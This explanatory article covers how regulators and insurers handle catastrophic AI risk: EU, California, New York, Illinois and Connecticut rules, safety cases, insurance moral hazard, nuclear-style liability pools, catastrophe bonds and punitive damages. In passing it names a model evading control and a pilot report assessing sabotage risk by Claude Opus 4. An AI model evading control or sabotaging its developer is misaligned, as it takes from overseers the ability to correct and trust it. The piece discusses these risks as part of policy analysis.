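Regulators have started to require evidence about catastrophic risks from the developers of the most powerful models.

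| Law | Who it applies to | Scenarios and tests | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk because training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Scenarios, model tests, and estimates of probability and severity | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
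| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers that have over $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developers must say whether they used any | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | A published safety framework | See below | In force from January 2027 |
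| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Audits of developers | Third-party audits, according to CSIS | Signed in July 2026 |

The EU code makes the most use of scenarios. A developer that signs it must look for risks beyond the four the code lists: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act.

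California lets developers choose their own risk assessment methods, but they must publish and follow them. Its law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or similar crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that cost businesses $10 billion would probably not qualify, so the insurer's largest scenario could be missing from a developer's legally required risk assessment.

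CSIS states that both Illinois and New York require third-party audits. The claim about New York is doubtful, because the state amended its act to follow California's closely, and California's does not require them. CSIS also criticises both states for not licensing auditors or setting standards for their independence, which would let developers choose lenient ones. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were lenient when the companies they inspected chose and paid them.

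From July 2027, Connecticut can license up to five private organisations to verify AI systems. The state will decide which harms they must address, and the organisations will design the tests. Companies can choose whether to take part, and a successful verification will count as evidence in their favour if someone sues them. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable for the harms its verification covers, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a risk. This presumption could protect a company whose system passed a poor test.

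### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to make a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting and give the argument and evidence for it. A list of required tests can leave a regulator with hundreds of results and no explanation of why they show the system is safe.

For the payment agent, the company could claim that a run of wrong payments lasting more than a day will happen less than once in 100 years. If ten errors a year reach the safeguards, this requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 get past all of them. The company could support the claim with a test of 3,000 staged errors, all of which the safeguards caught. It would also have to argue that the staged errors resembled real ones, that no single administrator could switch off every safeguard, and that nobody had changed the model since the test. A reviewer who doubts one of these points can ask for better evidence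 about it.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Safety cases are not always reliable. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe.

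AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Under its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low, and METR reviewed the report. Under the EU code, a developer must write something close to a safety case before release, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation stop being true.

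### When insurance makes people safer

Insurance can also make people less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more, and refusing to pay customers who break the policy's terms. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers of the company responsible. An airline loses passengers after a crash, so it has a strong reason to be careful even without insurance. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the developer's product, so they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Competition and overconfidence can also lead developers to spend too little on safety, which gives an insurer more to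 correct.

Whether the insurer does correct it depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, so that developers could not shop around for the laxest one. He would not let them use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its owner, because the money and the decisions would stay inside the same company.

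Insurers' record with cyberattacks is a reason to doubt that they will make AI safer. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced those inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than others do. But an insurer can reduce its claims by turning away risky customers, without making anyone safer. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which losses over four years rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, but careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance. Neither result shows how much harm the insurers prevented.

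### Who pays for the largest losses

Trout would prefer the specialised insurer to be a mutual, meaning one owned by its customers. American nuclear plants have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If five AI developers formed a mutual and shared losses equally, a $10 billion disaster at one would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. But the developers are rivals with secrets to protect. Several have also used the same testing company, so one weakness could cause losses at all of them.

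Governments could also cover losses beyond what the industry can pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, and the owners of all the reactors together cover about the next $13 billion. Above that, the act promises only that Congress will consider what further compensation is needed, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer of coverage. On the same terms, an AI disaster costing $100 billion would leave about $86.5 billion uncovered unless Congress approved more money.

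Reactors are few and easy to find, as CSIS points out, but a fault in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses around the world. An AI law would need to define in advance which losses count as one disaster and who decides. CSIS recommends preparing such a scheme now but waiting for better loss data before setting its size. Developers should also keep paying for the first layers, because a cheap government guarantee would create moral hazard.

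Catastrophe bonds are another source of money. Investors put up, for example, $500 million and receive interest well above the normal rate. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to pay claims. The money is set aside in advance, so investors can't fail to pay. But such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover for cyberattacks. Some researchers hope the bonds' prices would show how high investors think the risk is, but investors know far less than developers do. As with nuclear premiums, the price would also include an unknown extra charge for uncertainty.

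### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

A catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. Spending $100 million a year to remove the danger would therefore cost the developer more than it could expect to save.

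*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends larger punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A court could charge a developer for the danger that a smaller accident revealed. In the paper's example, $950 million of expected harm a year goes unpaid. If a related accident that the developer can afford happens once every ten years, the court would have to add $9.5 billion each time to cover the unpaid harm.

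To set that figure, the court needs the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right amount would be $95 million. Judges and juries would face the same lack of evidence as insurers, and lawyers on both sides would pay for expert estimates.

Punitive damages could also make liability harder to insure. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay them. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society. A developer that has to pay the damages itself has a stronger reason to be careful.

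Weil and colleagues also support compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. They doubt that most American courts would extend strict liability to AI agents unless a major event prompted them to. Suing the people who misuse AI may achieve little, because a terrorist group, for example, is unlikely to have enough money that a court could seize.

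None of these schemes can repair the worst losses, because compensation cannot bring back people who died in a pandemic, and nobody would be left to receive it after human extinction. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but they think covering smaller disasters with the same causes might help control the risk.

### Money and legal power

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, which gives it a reason to look for evidence that a developer would prefer to ignore. It can also change its terms every year without waiting for a new law. But a low coverage limit weakens its reason to look for evidence, because an insurer that pays at most $50 million gains little by finding out whether a disaster would cost $500 million or $10 billion.

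An insurer also has no power over a developer wealthy enough to turn down an inspection and pay its own losses. Regulators can act without the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But California's law does not let officials block a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

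Regulators don't lose money when their estimates are wrong, and they may face more criticism for a disaster than for delaying a useful product. But they can consider harm to uninsured people and get evidence that no insurer could. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An insurer could then lower its coverage limit or refuse cover without learning how the weapon or attack would work.
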